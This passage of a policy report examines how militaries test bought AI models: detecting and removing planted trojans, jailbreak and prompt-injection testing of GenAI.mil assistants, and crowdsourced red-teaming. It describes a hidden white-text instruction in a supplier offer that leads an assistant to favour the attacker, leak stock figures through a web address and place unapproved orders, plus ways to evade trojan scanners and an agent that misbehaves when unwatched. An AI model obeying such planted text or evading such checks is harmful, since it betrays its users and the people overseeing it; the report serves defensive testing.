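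The method can be fast. ICSI's detector checked all the models in one malware round in about ten minutes, though an object-detection round took 34 hours. Its main weakness is with large models, where a trojan can be spread over many tiny changes. The order of the units inside a model is also arbitrary, so two models that behave identically can store their weights in different places. Sorting the weights before comparing them raised one detector's AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on small models trained from scratch. But sorting lowered the AUC on some models that shared a common starting point, because it discarded useful information about position.

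### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the trigger. For the drone, it would start with clean pictures of launchers and a suspected target label, such as "civilian car." The computer then looks for one patch that changes the label on nearly all of them. Each altered picture is

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·t

Here x is the original picture, t is the pattern on the patch, and m marks where the patch goes, with values from 0 (leave the pixel alone) to 1 (cover it). The computer adjusts m and t, step by step, to make this sum as small as possible:

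average error in reaching the target label + λ·(size of m)

The number λ sets how heavily the search penalizes a large patch. The tester repeats the search for each pair of labels, or 12 times for the drone's four vehicle types. Almost any model will call a launcher a car if the patch is big enough to cover the launcher with a picture of a car. A result is suspicious if one pair of labels needs a far smaller patch than the rest.

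The search for a patch uses much the same mathematics as an evasion attack, but the same patch has to work on many pictures. Computing time rises quickly for models that draw boxes around objects, because the search must also cover which box to attack. Some older scanners would have needed about 50 hours per model in a round that allowed ten minutes. ODSCAN, a scanner from the Purdue University group, cut this to several hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early.

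### How well the detectors did

The table gives the best AUC score that Reese and colleagues list for each method in a round. Where they list several rounds, it gives the lowest and highest of these best scores.

| Type of model | Models built | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification | 6,790 | 0.99 (one round) | 0.86–0.93 |
| Object detection | 918 | 0.75–0.96 | 0.93–0.96 |
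| Text analysis | 6,882 | 0.77–0.97 | 0.92–0.95 |
| Agents trained by trial and error | 1,912 | 0.95–1.00 | 1.00 |
| Malware and network traffic | 2,568 | 0.72–0.99 | 0.71–0.99 |

For the agents, the figure under trigger inversion comes from a related technique that measures how each input affects the agent's choices.

Object detection is closest to the drone's task. The easier of its two rounds used one dataset and two model designs, and ODSCAN and ICSI's weight analysis both scored 0.96. The later round used more varied data and designs. ODSCAN still scored 0.93, but ICSI's weight analysis fell to 0.75, and a simpler form of weight analysis did little better than guessing. A drone model with its own design is probably more like the models in the later round.

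Detectors also overfitted, learning peculiarities of the practice models that did not hold elsewhere. NIST tested detectors from each of three image rounds on models from all three. SRI's detectors from the last of these rounds did well on that round but poorly on the two earlier ones. Detectors from a Purdue and Rutgers group carried over better with each round. Many detectors were also very sensitive to training settings, such as the learning rate and the number of passes through the data. A supplier may use different settings, so a buyer can't assume that the published scores apply to the supplier's model.

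### Trojans that nobody planted

Even without an attacker, a model can pick up a weakness that works like a trojan, which researchers call a natural trojan. If most of the cows in the training pictures stand on grass, the model may treat grass as a sign of a cow. The drone's model might similarly learn that vehicles on gray asphalt are civilian cars. A gray tarpaulin beside a launcher could then act as a trigger.

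Natural trojans caused many false alarms in TrojAI, because trigger inversion finds them too. A method called Ex-Ray is meant to distinguish them from planted ones. It first finds the smallest set of internal features that separates two classes, such as launchers and cars, so that swapping those features makes the model classify a launcher as a car and a car as a launcher. If a reconstructed trigger works through much the same features, Ex-Ray classifies it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of one scanner by 17 to 41 percent.

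A natural trojan, which nobody planted, is not evidence that the supplier was dishonest, but it still leaves the army vulnerable. An enemy who discovers that a gray tarpaulin fools the model can use it just as well as a planted diamond trigger.

### Language models

The language-model results include perfect scores, but Reese and colleagues still describe these models as an unsolved security problem. The perfect scores came from an easy version of the task. In the first language-model round, each trigger was a fixed phrase that produced a fixed response, and some models would complete the phrase when given only part of it. A model trained on the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer" would add "laboratory thermometer" whenever "mercury" appeared in its input.

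The Purdue group's detector, BAIT, looked for the planted response instead of the trigger. It added each word or word fragment in the model's vocabulary to the end of many unrelated prompts, as the possible start of a planted response, and checked how the model continued. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, but a trojaned model tends to produce the planted text once it is given the first word. BAIT and a detector from SRI both scored an AUC of 1.00 in that round.

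The secret test set had only 12 models. If six of them contained trojans, a detector that caught all six could still have a true miss rate as high as 39 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The testers had also selected trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time. They later took four detectors with perfect scores and tried them on models with less reliable triggers. In the worst case, performance dropped to about the level of guessing. In a similar experiment with question-answering models, the AUC typically fell by less than 0.05, so unreliable triggers don't always help the attacker. But an enemy with many launchers might accept a trigger that works half the time.

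Later trojans had no fixed response. One model answered the user's question correctly, then advertised an invented product related to it. Other researchers have used a whole topic, such as computer science, as the trigger, or built an agent that misbehaves only when it infers that nobody is watching. Trigger inversion has no short phrase to reconstruct in these cases. The largest TrojAI models had 9 billion parameters, and many commercial models are far larger.

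### Removing a trojan

A buyer who can't find a trojan might still try to block or remove it. Some methods reject suspicious inputs, and others blur or filter every input to try to destroy the trigger. A third approach changes the model. In one example, Selective Amnesia, engineers first retrain the model on clean pictures with random labels to erase both the trojan and the model's ability to do its proper task. They then retrain it with a small set of correct labels to restore that ability.

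TrojAI scored these methods by a measure called fidelity:

fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

A is the attack success rate and C is ordinary accuracy, with 0 marking the value before the treatment and 1 the value after it. If a treatment cuts the attack success rate from 90 to 18 percent and lowers accuracy from 95 to 90 percent, fidelity is 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.76.

The best image result that Reese and colleagues describe came from a method that corrects a model's internal signals while the model is running. It reached a fidelity of 0.94 or 0.97 (they give both figures), compared with 0.52 for simply pruning weights, and left an attack success rate of 7 percent. SRI developed the method on 288 street-sign models, half of them with known trojans, and few buyers would have such a collection for their own system.

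Language models were much harder to repair. On a leaderboard with entries up to December 2024, the best fidelity was 0.52, and the triggers still worked 66 percent of the time after that entry's repairs. NIST's own example code, a template for packaging software, scored 0.45. An entry can score this high with little or no repair because the formula gives clean models full marks for the attack part of the score. Another entry cut the attack success rate to about 41 percent, but its models then scored only 25 percent on a four-choice general-knowledge test, no better than guessing.

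Reese and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet remove a trojan and be sure that the model is clean. A repaired model would therefore need to go through all its acceptance tests again, and the army would have to accept some risk that the trigger still works.

### What an alarm means

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how common trojans are. Suppose suppliers deliver 1,000 models, 10 of which contain trojans, and a detector catches 90 percent of the trojans but falsely flags 5 percent of the clean models. It catches 9 trojaned models, misses 1, and flags about 50 clean ones, so only about 15 percent of its alarms are real.

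In general, if p is the share of models with trojans, c is the share of trojans the detector catches, and a is its false-alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = p·c / (p·c + (1 − p)·a)

About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. At that rate (p = 0.5), 95 percent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A convincing result in a challenge round can therefore be weak evidence in a purchase if trojans are much rarer among delivered models.

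The detector in this example is also better than many of those in TrojAI. If the scores of clean and trojaned models form two bell curves of equal width, a detector needs an AUC of about 0.98 to catch 90 percent of trojaned models with a 5 percent false-alarm rate. ODSCAN scored roughly 0.93 in the harder object-detection round. At that AUC, a detector set to catch 90 percent of trojaned models would also flag about 21 percent of clean ones, and only about 4 percent of its alarms would be real.

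Nobody knows what share of military models contain trojans. TrojAI researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack, which suggests that planted trojans are rare there. The same may not be true of military models, because a foreign intelligence service has much more reason to target a reconnaissance drone than a hobbyist's image classifier.

A detector is still useful for deciding which models deserve a closer look. In the example, 1 percent of all models are trojaned, compared with about 0.1 percent of those the detector does not flag. If the army ran a second detector with the same error rates on the 58 flagged models, it would flag about 8 trojaned and 2 or 3 clean ones. This assumes that the two detectors make unrelated mistakes, but a natural trojan could easily fool both.

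### What a buyer can do next

An alarm from weight analysis gives the army only a score, which the company can dispute. Trigger inversion produces a pattern that testers could print, attach to a launcher mock-up and fly the drone past. If the model calls the launcher a car, the army has grounds to demand a repair under the robustness clause, whether or not anyone planted the weakness.

Reconstructed triggers can be hard to recognize. Carnegie Mellon researchers used an image generator to make them clearer, and 100 survey participants tried to pick the true trigger from eight options. They recognized a clownfish patch 92 percent of the time but a wood-grain texture only 5 percent. An inspector who can't tell what the pattern represents will struggle to identify which real objects might set it off.

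Both methods normally need the model's parameters, which the sample clause already gives the red team. Trigger inversion also needs some clean pictures. Weight analysis needs comparable models, and TrojAI supplied 121 for practice in its harder object-detection round. To match that, the army would have to train more than a hundred versions of the drone's model, about half of them with planted trojans, and perhaps repeat this when the company changed the design. A buyer has fewer options if the supplier offers only a remote service, though the Purdue group tested BAIT on three OpenAI models without access to their parameters.

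Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up an AI red team or a certification body to test models before using them in critical systems. Their discussion of TrojAI's commercial and governmental impact does not describe any agency accepting or rejecting a purchase based on a detector's results.

### When the attacker has the detector too

TrojAI published its practice models, and several teams released their code. This helps buyers, but an attacker can use the same material to train a trojaned model, scan it, and try again until the scanner finds nothing. TrojAI researchers showed that such evasion is possible with GRASP, a technique that changes how the model responds near the trigger so that a gradient-based search no longer finds it, while the trigger keeps working. An attacker could also try to evade weight analysis by looking for parameters that produce ordinary statistics.

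The buyer can make this harder by using several detectors and keeping its choice of them secret. Combinations of detectors from different TrojAI teams did better than combinations from a single team, although the gains varied on models held back until the end. A detector's measured catch rate still applies only to attackers like those in the test. An attacker who has practiced against the detector could have a much better chance of evading it than the one in ten in the earlier example.

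### Controlling where data and models come from

The alternative is to control what goes into the model. The company can record the source of every picture and base model and calculate a hash for each file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. If the base model's hash doesn't match the one its original publisher gives, the company has the wrong file. This check would expose a substitute model uploaded under a similar name, however well its trojan was hidden, and natural trojans can't cause false alarms.

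Hashes also help protect picture collections that consist of links to many separate websites. Will Pearce pointed out at a security conference in 2023 that an attacker could buy an expired domain and replace the site's pictures, and developers would go on downloading them. Checking the downloads against recorded hashes would expose the replacement. But hashes can't show that the pictures were free of tampering when the hashes were recorded, and they offer little protection against an insider. Reese and colleagues cite news reports about an intern at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, who allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

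Origin controls should come first for the drone, because a mismatched hash is much clearer evidence than a detector's score. They can also improve detection, because testers who know which base model the company started from can subtract its weights and look only at the changes. This raised the AUC of one weight-analysis method from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models, though it made little difference in some other rounds.

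Good records also help the army trace a suspicious trigger. If trigger inversion finds the white diamond in the delivered model, the army could train several new copies from the verified base model and the recorded pictures. If the diamond fools the copies too, the problem lies in the pictures, the base model or the training method, and may be natural. If it fools only the delivered model, the army should ask who had access to that model's parameters.

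## How are commercial language models attacked in tests before military use?

The checks on the drone's model require access to its parameters and training pictures, and a version that stays the same while testers work. An army that buys a commercial language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, may get none of these, because it is paying for a service, which the provider keeps changing.

The main US case is GenAI.mil, the Department of Defense's portal for AI tools, which opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. On August 31, 2026, the department added military versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok. By then, more than 1.7 million people had used the portal, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

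### Why the usual tests fit poorly

A weapon test starts with a requirement and at least one concrete mission, but a general assistant has hundreds of uses. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) lists summarizing policy, reviewing contracts and writing compliance checklists. Military Times reports that nine writers in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps also used GenAI.mil to produce a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks, a job that traditionally takes a much larger staff six to nine months. A false statement in an operations order could send a unit to the wrong place, a much greater harm than an error in a travel form would cause. Testers who rank attacks by their harm to the mission would have to repeat the ranking for each important use, and users will keep finding new uses.

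The sequence of weapon tests is also meant for a fairly stable design that reaches the troops in stages. But a company can replace a language model overnight, and a portal can offer everyone the new version at once. The assistant's behavior also depends on the documents and tools the military connects to it, so testing the model alone covers only part of the system.

Tests of language models are also harder to score. The drone's model gives one of four labels, and testers know which is correct, but a language model can answer the same question in many acceptable ways and may answer differently each time. Manual 5000.101 requires attacks on models but excludes generative AI, so program offices have to choose both the attacks and the scoring measures.

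### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

A jailbreak is an input, typed by the attacker, that gets a model to break the rules its developer or owner has set. Suppose an assistant must not reveal the contents of restricted files. An attacker might ask for a file directly, be refused, and then ask for a short story in which a clerk reads the file aloud.

In prompt injection, an attacker supplies text that the model wrongly treats as instructions to follow. The attacker can type the text directly or hide it in a document or web page that an honest user asks the model to read. The hidden version is called indirect prompt injection, and it makes the user a victim of the attack.

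The attack works because a language model receives everything as one long piece of text. The owner's standing instructions (the system prompt) come first, followed by the user's request and any documents. Training teaches the model to give some parts more authority than others, but no firm barrier separates the commands from the material they apply to. The model can therefore treat a sentence in a supplier's brochure as an instruction that conflicts with the officer's request.

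Jailbreaks matter in a military system when a user is disloyal or an enemy has stolen an account. When GenAI.mil launched, experts warned that prompt injection could enable espionage if an enemy compromised accounts or workstations, according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches new Gemini based AI platform*. Indirect prompt injection, which hides instructions in a document, doesn't require a disloyal user or a stolen account, because an honest user can open the document.

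Such text could enter GenAI.mil in several places. In its launch announcement, the Department of War presented Gemini's use of retrieved documents and Google Search as a way to make answers more reliable. Search may well reduce invented facts, but it also lets anyone who can publish a web page put text in front of the model. ChatGPT Mil accepts files, and Grok for Government has persistent projects and reusable "playbooks" for storing an organization's knowledge, as MeriTalk describes. A hidden instruction in a shared playbook might affect everyone who used it.

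### What testers check

Suppose the army in the drone example gives its supply staff a language-model assistant. It reads suppliers' offers, searches the web, keeps notes from one day to the next and drafts orders for spare parts. One supplier sends an offer for propellers with an extra paragraph in white text on a white page. The officer sees an ordinary offer, but the model also reads a command to recommend this supplier and to open a web address that contains the unit's stock figures. Opening the address would send those figures to whoever owns the website.

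Testers would first list everything the assistant reads and everything it can do. They would then try to connect the two:

| Question | Attack | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Does it follow hidden commands? | White text in an offer, a comment in a spreadsheet, a paragraph on a web page | The assistant recommends the attacker's supplier |
| Does it leak information? | A command to put stock figures in a web address | The testers' own web server receives the figures |
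| Does it act without permission? | A command to order 500 propellers | An order goes out without an officer's approval |
| Does the attack persist? | A command to save itself in the assistant's notes | The assistant follows it again the next day |
| Does it respect access limits? | Many rewordings of a request for another unit's files | The assistant reveals any part of a file the user may not open |

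Some of these failures are easy to detect automatically. The testers can put an invented figure, such as 4,817 propellers, in the stock list and nowhere else. If that number reaches their server, they know the data leaked. A changed recommendation is harder to interpret, since the supplier may have made the best offer anyway. The testers therefore run the same offer without the hidden paragraph and compare the results.

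Testers should also measure what the model does separately from the harm that follows. Suppose that in 20 of 400 trials, the assistant obeys a hidden command to order propellers and drafts an order. Officers reject 17 of the drafts and approve 3. The attack succeeds against the model 5 percent of the time and against the whole system 0.75 percent of the time. The lower figure depends on how carefully officers read the drafts, so testers need to measure it with ordinary staff on a busy day.

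A defense that blocks any document containing commands can make the assistant useless for military work, because operations orders and maintenance manuals consist largely of instructions. Testers should count the harmless documents the assistant refuses to handle, just as the drone's testers count false alarms.

The best fix may be outside the model. If the army removes the assistant's web access while it handles stock figures, the assistant can't leak them through the web address, even if attackers can still manipulate the model. Similarly, Military Times notes that Navy guidance prohibits putting personal and health data into GenAI.mil. Testers could check whether software enforces that rule or whether sailors have to remember it.

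The test range needs strict isolation because models under cyber evaluation reached real outside systems in 2026, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. The Hugging Face breach prompted an appeal to Congress, described in *Bipartisan Lawmakers Press House Leaders on AI Risks* (Camden, 2026).

### Why one success in a hundred matters

An attack that usually fails can still be dangerous if the attacker can repeat it cheaply. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

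1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 200 independent attempts has about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. The chance exceeds 50 percent after 69 attempts. An enemy could make 200 attempts by sending one altered offer to each of 200 supply offices.

If an attack succeeds about 1 percent of the time, testers who try it 100 times have a 37 percent chance of seeing no success. If the army wants the chance of any success in 200 attempts to stay below 5 percent, the attack may succeed no more than about once in 3,900 attempts. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would need roughly 11,700 attempts without a success. That many attempts would be impractical with drones and painted launchers, but one computer could run them in about 33 hours at ten seconds each.

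As with the paint patterns, repeats of a single attack text are not independent attempts. If 1 in 100 texts always works and the rest never do, sending one randomly chosen text 200 times gives the attacker a 1 percent chance of succeeding. Sending 200 different randomly chosen texts raises that chance to about 87 percent. Testers should therefore report both how many texts they wrote and how often they ran each one.

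An attacker who learns from failed attempts could do better than the formula predicts. An enemy can also practice on the public version of a commercial model, much as it could use a substitute for the drone's model. Testers should check how many of the resulting attacks still work against the military's own system prompt and filters.

The army can't rely on the attack success rate from a company's own tests. Those tests may have used different tools and documents from the army's, and an attacker can do much less with an assistant that can only write text than with one that can place orders.

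### What the public knows about the GenAI.mil tests

Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) describes "months of security testing" of ChatGPT, not of Grok. Work on the military version began in February 2026. In June an OpenAI official expected it to be ready in early July, but it appeared almost two months later. Problems found in testing or a shortage of computing capacity could explain the delay.

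An unnamed former defense official who had been involved in such tests described the general process to Nextgov. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, builds the environment for the model. The National Security Agency (NSA) looks for ways that attackers could get in or the model could get out. The attacks the official described target the environment, and it is not public whether the NSA also fed the model hostile documents. The official did not say that ChatGPT or Grok had gone through every step.

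The published standard is Impact Level 5, which both models have met. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, explains that the department uses impact levels to judge whether cloud services can safely store its data. Level 5 is the highest level for sensitive but unclassified information. It covers the servers and the data on them, not how a model responds to prompt injection.

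The paragraph hidden in white text in the propeller offer shows why the army needs both. An authorized user uploads the file to an accredited server, where the model reads it and may recommend the wrong supplier even though nobody has broken into the system. Good hosting can limit the damage, for instance by blocking the connection that would send the stock figures out. OpenAI also promised that data on GenAI.mil would stay in the government environment and would not be used to train its public models. Neither measure shows how often the model follows the instructions in the hidden paragraph.

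Official statements tend to blur the difference between accreditation and adversarial testing. The Department of War's launch announcement said Impact Level 5 certification made the tools "secure for operational use." In its August release on ChatGPT Mil, the department reported the accreditation but named no adversarial test, tester or result. OpenAI mentioned safeguards in the model and the platform but also gave no results.

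The department may have attacked these models thoroughly and kept the findings secret. It has good reasons not to publish a working attack, but it could release the number of attempts, the kinds of attack and the success rates without helping an enemy much. It has published a total of findings before. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that an exercise with language models for military medicine found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases.

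Pentagon and OpenAI officials told Nextgov that they don't want to use the models on GenAI.mil for combat, which somewhat limits the harm a successful attack could do. But in May 2026 the department also announced agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to deploy their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use," according to Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. An outsider would find it harder to reach an assistant on a classified network, but the assistant could still read a captured document or intercepted message that an enemy had written to manipulate it.

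### Testing again after an update

A small change by the company can make an earlier test's results invalid. In 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler." The safety researcher Heidy Khlaaf attributed this to a new system prompt from Grok's developers. AI Now Institute's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes her as saying that independent assessment has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The incident shows that a few sentences of instructions can change a model's behavior without retraining, but it involved the public chatbot and is not evidence of a fault in the military version.

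A contract should define a "change" as any change to theSystem prompt, the filters, the connected tools or the model itself. It should require the company to give notice of each change and let testers try the new version before users get it. The Federation of American Scientists memo likewise calls for benchmark tests after a purchase and for testing led by the department instead of the vendor.

After each update, testers can repeat a fixed set of attacks to compare versions. Suppose 4 of 2,000 attacks succeed against the old version of the supply assistant and 14 of 2,000 against the new one. If the versions were equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 3 percent of the time. With 200 attacks on each version, testers would expect at most one or two successes against each, too few to tell the versions apart.

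Testers also need new attacks each time, as with the paint patterns, and must repeat the work for each model on the portal. The department wants several suppliers so that it does not depend on one, and users can pick a different model for each task. With three models, the 2,000 attacks become 6,000 every time all three change.

The army could reduce this work by keeping one version for a year, but it would also keep any flaws the company fixed in newer versions. A sensible compromise is to run a short set of tests on urgent security fixes and the full set on all other updates.

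### How much to leave to the companies

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said at a conference in June 2026 that AI companies had a responsibility to be "careful and thoughtful" about the "weaponization potential" of their models. Stassis (2026) reports in *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation* that he was worried about models that could serve as cyber weapons, such as Anthropic's Mythos. He was not discussing attacks on the military's own assistants.

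His argument applies only partly here. A company controls how it trains a model and can test it against thousands of known jailbreaks. But it may not know which files a supply office connects to the assistant, or that a tired officer approves every draft. The military has to test for these problems itself or give an independent team enough access to do so.

A Senate bill of October 2026 would give the Pentagon more information from the companies. Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act of 2026. According to Vincent, the bill would give the secretary of defense 180 days to issue reporting rules for companies with AI contracts worth at least $100 million, subject to some further conditions. Those companies would have to:

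- describe their security measures and who has access to their models' parameters and training
- disclose past evasions of safeguards and actions that a model took unprompted
- report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's parameters, within 72 hours of discovery
- report a serious vulnerability or worrying behavior within seven days of finding that it is material
- certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate and complete

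Such reports would help testers decide what to attack. If OpenAI disclosed that a certain kind of hidden instruction had evaded its safeguards, testers could try it on ChatGPT Mil the same week. But the seven-day deadline starts only once the company decides that a problem is material, so it could delay a report by deciding slowly or avoid one by judging the problem too leniently. Companies also have to report only what they already know, so testers would still need to attack the assistant while it is using the military's own documents and tools.

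No committee vote on the bill had been reported by early December 2026. Gillibrand's earlier bill on the department's use of AI, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4656* (2026), went to the Armed Services Committee in June. Similar rules could become law through the annual defense authorization bill instead. In Fox's *Sen. Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks describes a provision for that bill that would require AI contractors to report potential insider threats. The Senate committee's version would also create a repository of AI failures, unintended behavior and near misses, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

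## What do bug bounties and crowdsourced exercises add?

The supply assistant's testers could run thousands of attack texts, but if a few specialists wrote them all, the texts would probably repeat the same tricks. An army can get more ideas by inviting other people to attack the system. In a bug bounty, the owner of a system pays people who find flaws in it. In a crowdsourced exercise, a large group, paid or unpaid, attacks a system at the owner's invitation. The Department of Defense has used such methods on websites since 2016 and on language models since 2024. These methods can find problems that a small team would miss, but there is no public evidence that the language-model exercises changed a purchase.

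### How a bounty works

Suppose the army runs a four-week bounty on the website where companies upload offers for drone parts. It first sets the scope, which allows participants to attack the website but not to enter the supply network behind it or knock the site offline. The published rules also give legal permission, because breaking into someone else's computer without it is a crime in the United States, even with good intentions. *VDPCollect* (2025) describes a dataset of 3,462 websites with disclosure policies, which researchers can use to find where they may test.

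A participant who finds a way to read a rival company's offer sends in a report with the steps to repeat the attack. Staff then triage the reports by repeating the steps, checking whether anyone has already reported the flaw, and rating the harm it could do. The army usually pays more for serious flaws and pays only the first person to report each valid flaw, which gives participants a reason to look for flaws they can find quickly.

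The website's engineers then repair the flaw, and someone tries the attack again. The DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Myte Byte* (2025) reports 128 successful repairs and 29 failed attempts in a disclosure program for defense contractors in 2025, a failure rate of nearly one in five.

The US military's bug bounties began in 2016 with Hack the Pentagon. For years, each one had a fixed period, scope and set of partners. But the Department of War also describes a later bounty that kept a few public websites open to attack for a year. The success of the first bounty led to a standing disclosure program in November 2016, through which people can report flaws at any time for recognition instead of money.

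By April 2026 the standing program had received 59,698 reports and processed 33,086 of them, about 55 percent, as actionable, according to the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes April 2026* (2026), which labels the larger number "vulnerabilities." In April alone, 107 of 253 reports were actionable. One researcher found an unprotected software interface that exposed usernames and scrambled passwords, including those of administrators. The center's count of participants is less dependable, because its total since launch fell from 7,833 researchers in the DoD Cyber Crime Center's *Bug Bytes November 2025* (2025) to 5,749 five months later.

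Hack the Pentagon may struggle to continue. The Defense Digital Service, which ran it, has closed, and the DoD Cyber Crime Center has taken over the program. According to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025), the center sought money for new bounties in the budget cycle for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027.

### A bounty for biased answers

The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) adapted the method to language models in its Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming program. The first bounty, overseen by the software firms ConductorAI and Bugcrowd, was due to run from January 29 to February 27, 2024 (Nextgov, *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems*, 2024). Inside Defense reported that participants needed no coding experience, and they could earn money from department funds. Craig Martell, then head of the office, said in the Pentagon's announcement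 that the results "could powerfully impact future DoD AI policies and adoption" (quoted in ExecutiveGov, 2024).

The office promised a second bounty would soon follow. A later department release mentions a paid exercise "in the spring of 2024," which could be the second bounty but is more likely the first, loosely dated.

*Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*, by the winner, securingdev, is the most detailed public account. Participants typed invented but plausible military tasks into a chat window connected to an open-source model. They looked for and reported answers that favored or discriminated against groups protected by US law. The first 35 people with five valid findings qualified for a second round, where most of the prize money went to the top three. The winner submitted 150 findings. The model treated pregnant women unfairly, assumed senior officers were men, and preferred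 companies led by men with English names.

In one test, the model chose the same three people from a list of five, ten times in a row. There are ten possible trios, so if the model chose at random, the chance of ten identical choices would be

(1/10)⁹, or one in a billion

The winner gave a much more cautious figure of less than 0.06 percent. Either figure rules out a random choice, but neither proves bias. A language model set to give its most likely answer will repeat that answer whatever the basis for its choice, and the three people may have had the best records. A tester who suspects bias against women should swap the names on the records and check whether the model picks the same names or the same records. The winner moved toward this approach during the contest, holding most of a prompt constant and changing one thing at a time.

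Triage was difficult because the staff had no agreed categories for bias and no clear guidelines for recognizing it. They rejected some findings because the model had used words such as "might" or "likely," and the organizers changed some rules between rounds. When the winner asked the staff to correct the priority of about a dozen findings, the staff reclassified those findings as "Not Applicable." Staff can usually settle an argument about a website flaw by repeating the attack, but after repeating a prompt and reproducing the model's answer, people may still disagree about whether the answer is biased.

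### The military medicine pilot

In the fall of 2024 the program moved on to medicine. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that organizes public tests of AI, ran a pilot with the Defense Health Agency and the office that manages the military's health software. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts. They compared how well three popular language models summarized clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots.

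The participants were volunteers from the military health system, not the general public. The organizers hid the models' identities to prevent bias and told participants to use fictional patients, according to DefenseScoop's *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*. A doctor might have invented a patient with chest pain, asked each model for advice, and reported any answer that seemed dangerous or unfair.

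The department announced the results on January 2, 2025, in a release reproduced in OrangeSlices AI's *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. The department reported more than 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. It also promised benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors and tools, which a buyer could use to give every competing product the same difficult cases and compare the answers. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the CDAO was writing a playbook to help other parts of the department run their own exercises.

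### What a count of 800 can show

Participants averaged about four findings each, but the department has not published the number of conversations. If they reported at most one problem per conversation, 800 findings would mean a problem in 40 percent of 2,000 conversations, or 2 percent of 40,000. Neither figure would show how often a model fails in an ordinary clinic, because the participants were trying to find problems. The department also didn't publish totals by model or task, so outsiders can't tell which model did best.

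Some findings may be duplicates. If 30 doctors notice that a model leaves drug allergies out of its summaries, they have made 30 reports of one weakness. Organizers can learn something from duplicates if they record them. Suppose two groups test the same model separately. One finds 60 distinct flaws, the other finds 50, and 30 appear on both lists. A rough estimate of the total number of flaws is

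60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together the groups have found 80 flaws, so about 20 remain. This estimate assumes that the groups work independently and that every flaw is equally easy to find. In practice both groups tend to find the easy ones, so more than 20 probably remain.

The findings could also differ greatly in severity, but the department published no severity ratings. A summary that omits a penicillin allergy could kill a patient, while one that gets a patient's rank wrong might only cause annoyance.

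It also combined biases with vulnerabilities, which can need different tests and repairs. A chatbot that takes chest pain less seriously in women can harm patients without an attacker. An attacker can cause harm on purpose by hiding text in a referral letter that makes the model omit an allergy from its summary. A bias becomes a vulnerability only if an attacker has some way to exploit it. MeriTalk's Perez reported "more than 800 vulnerabilities," leaving out the word "potential" and, at first mention, the biases.

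### What happened to the promised benchmarks

Searches in late 2026 found no public copy of the benchmark datasets or the playbook, and no purchase that officials had linked to them. The department may be using them privately. A buyer has good reason to keep test cases secret from vendors, but could still disclose that they exist and how products scored on them.

An obvious use for the datasets would have been in a later purchase, the Defense Health Agency's Clinical AI Agent. The tool listens to appointments and drafts clinical notes, a task close to the note summarization in the pilot. The agency tried it at four military medical facilities from October 31 to December 11, 2025. Citing the trial's success, the agency introduced the tool at military hospitals and clinics worldwide in 2026, according to its *Ambient listening to support warfighters* (2026).

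The Defense Health Agency's *McChord Clinic improves healthcare experience with ambient listening technology* (2026) describes consistently positive feedback from the trial, site visits and meetings. Feedback can show whether doctors like a tool, but doctors may not notice if it makes more mistakes with some groups of patients than others. GovCIO Media & Research's *Pentagon Rolls Out AI Medical Scribe in Clinical Care* explains that clinicians must review and approve each draft, which should catch some errors. The article mentions neither the 2024 pilot nor its benchmarks.

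The crowdsourcing program's future is unclear. In August 2025 the department moved the CDAO under its research and engineering chief. A month later, Matthew Johnson, who had led the medical pilot, still listed crowdsourcing in his slides, *Operationalizing AI Assurance* (Johnson, 2025), as one of three approaches to checking AI, along with automation and drawing on several disciplines. The slides also mention red-teaming the most advanced ("frontier") AI models.

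That work may have replaced the crowdsourced exercises. HigherGov's *Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer (CDAO) Activities*, a summary of budget papers, describes a Frontier AI Red Teaming Program. The budget line that paid for the responsible-AI division fell from about $9.3 million in fiscal 2025 to a request of zero for fiscal 2026. The department was moving this work to other budget lines, so the request doesn't prove that the work stopped. But the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's *Organization*, which covers the office's history through 2026, lists no crowdsourced exercise, and the office's undated page on AI assurance contains only the words "Coming Soon." There was no public sign of a new exercise under the program in 2026.

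### Crowds and professional red teams

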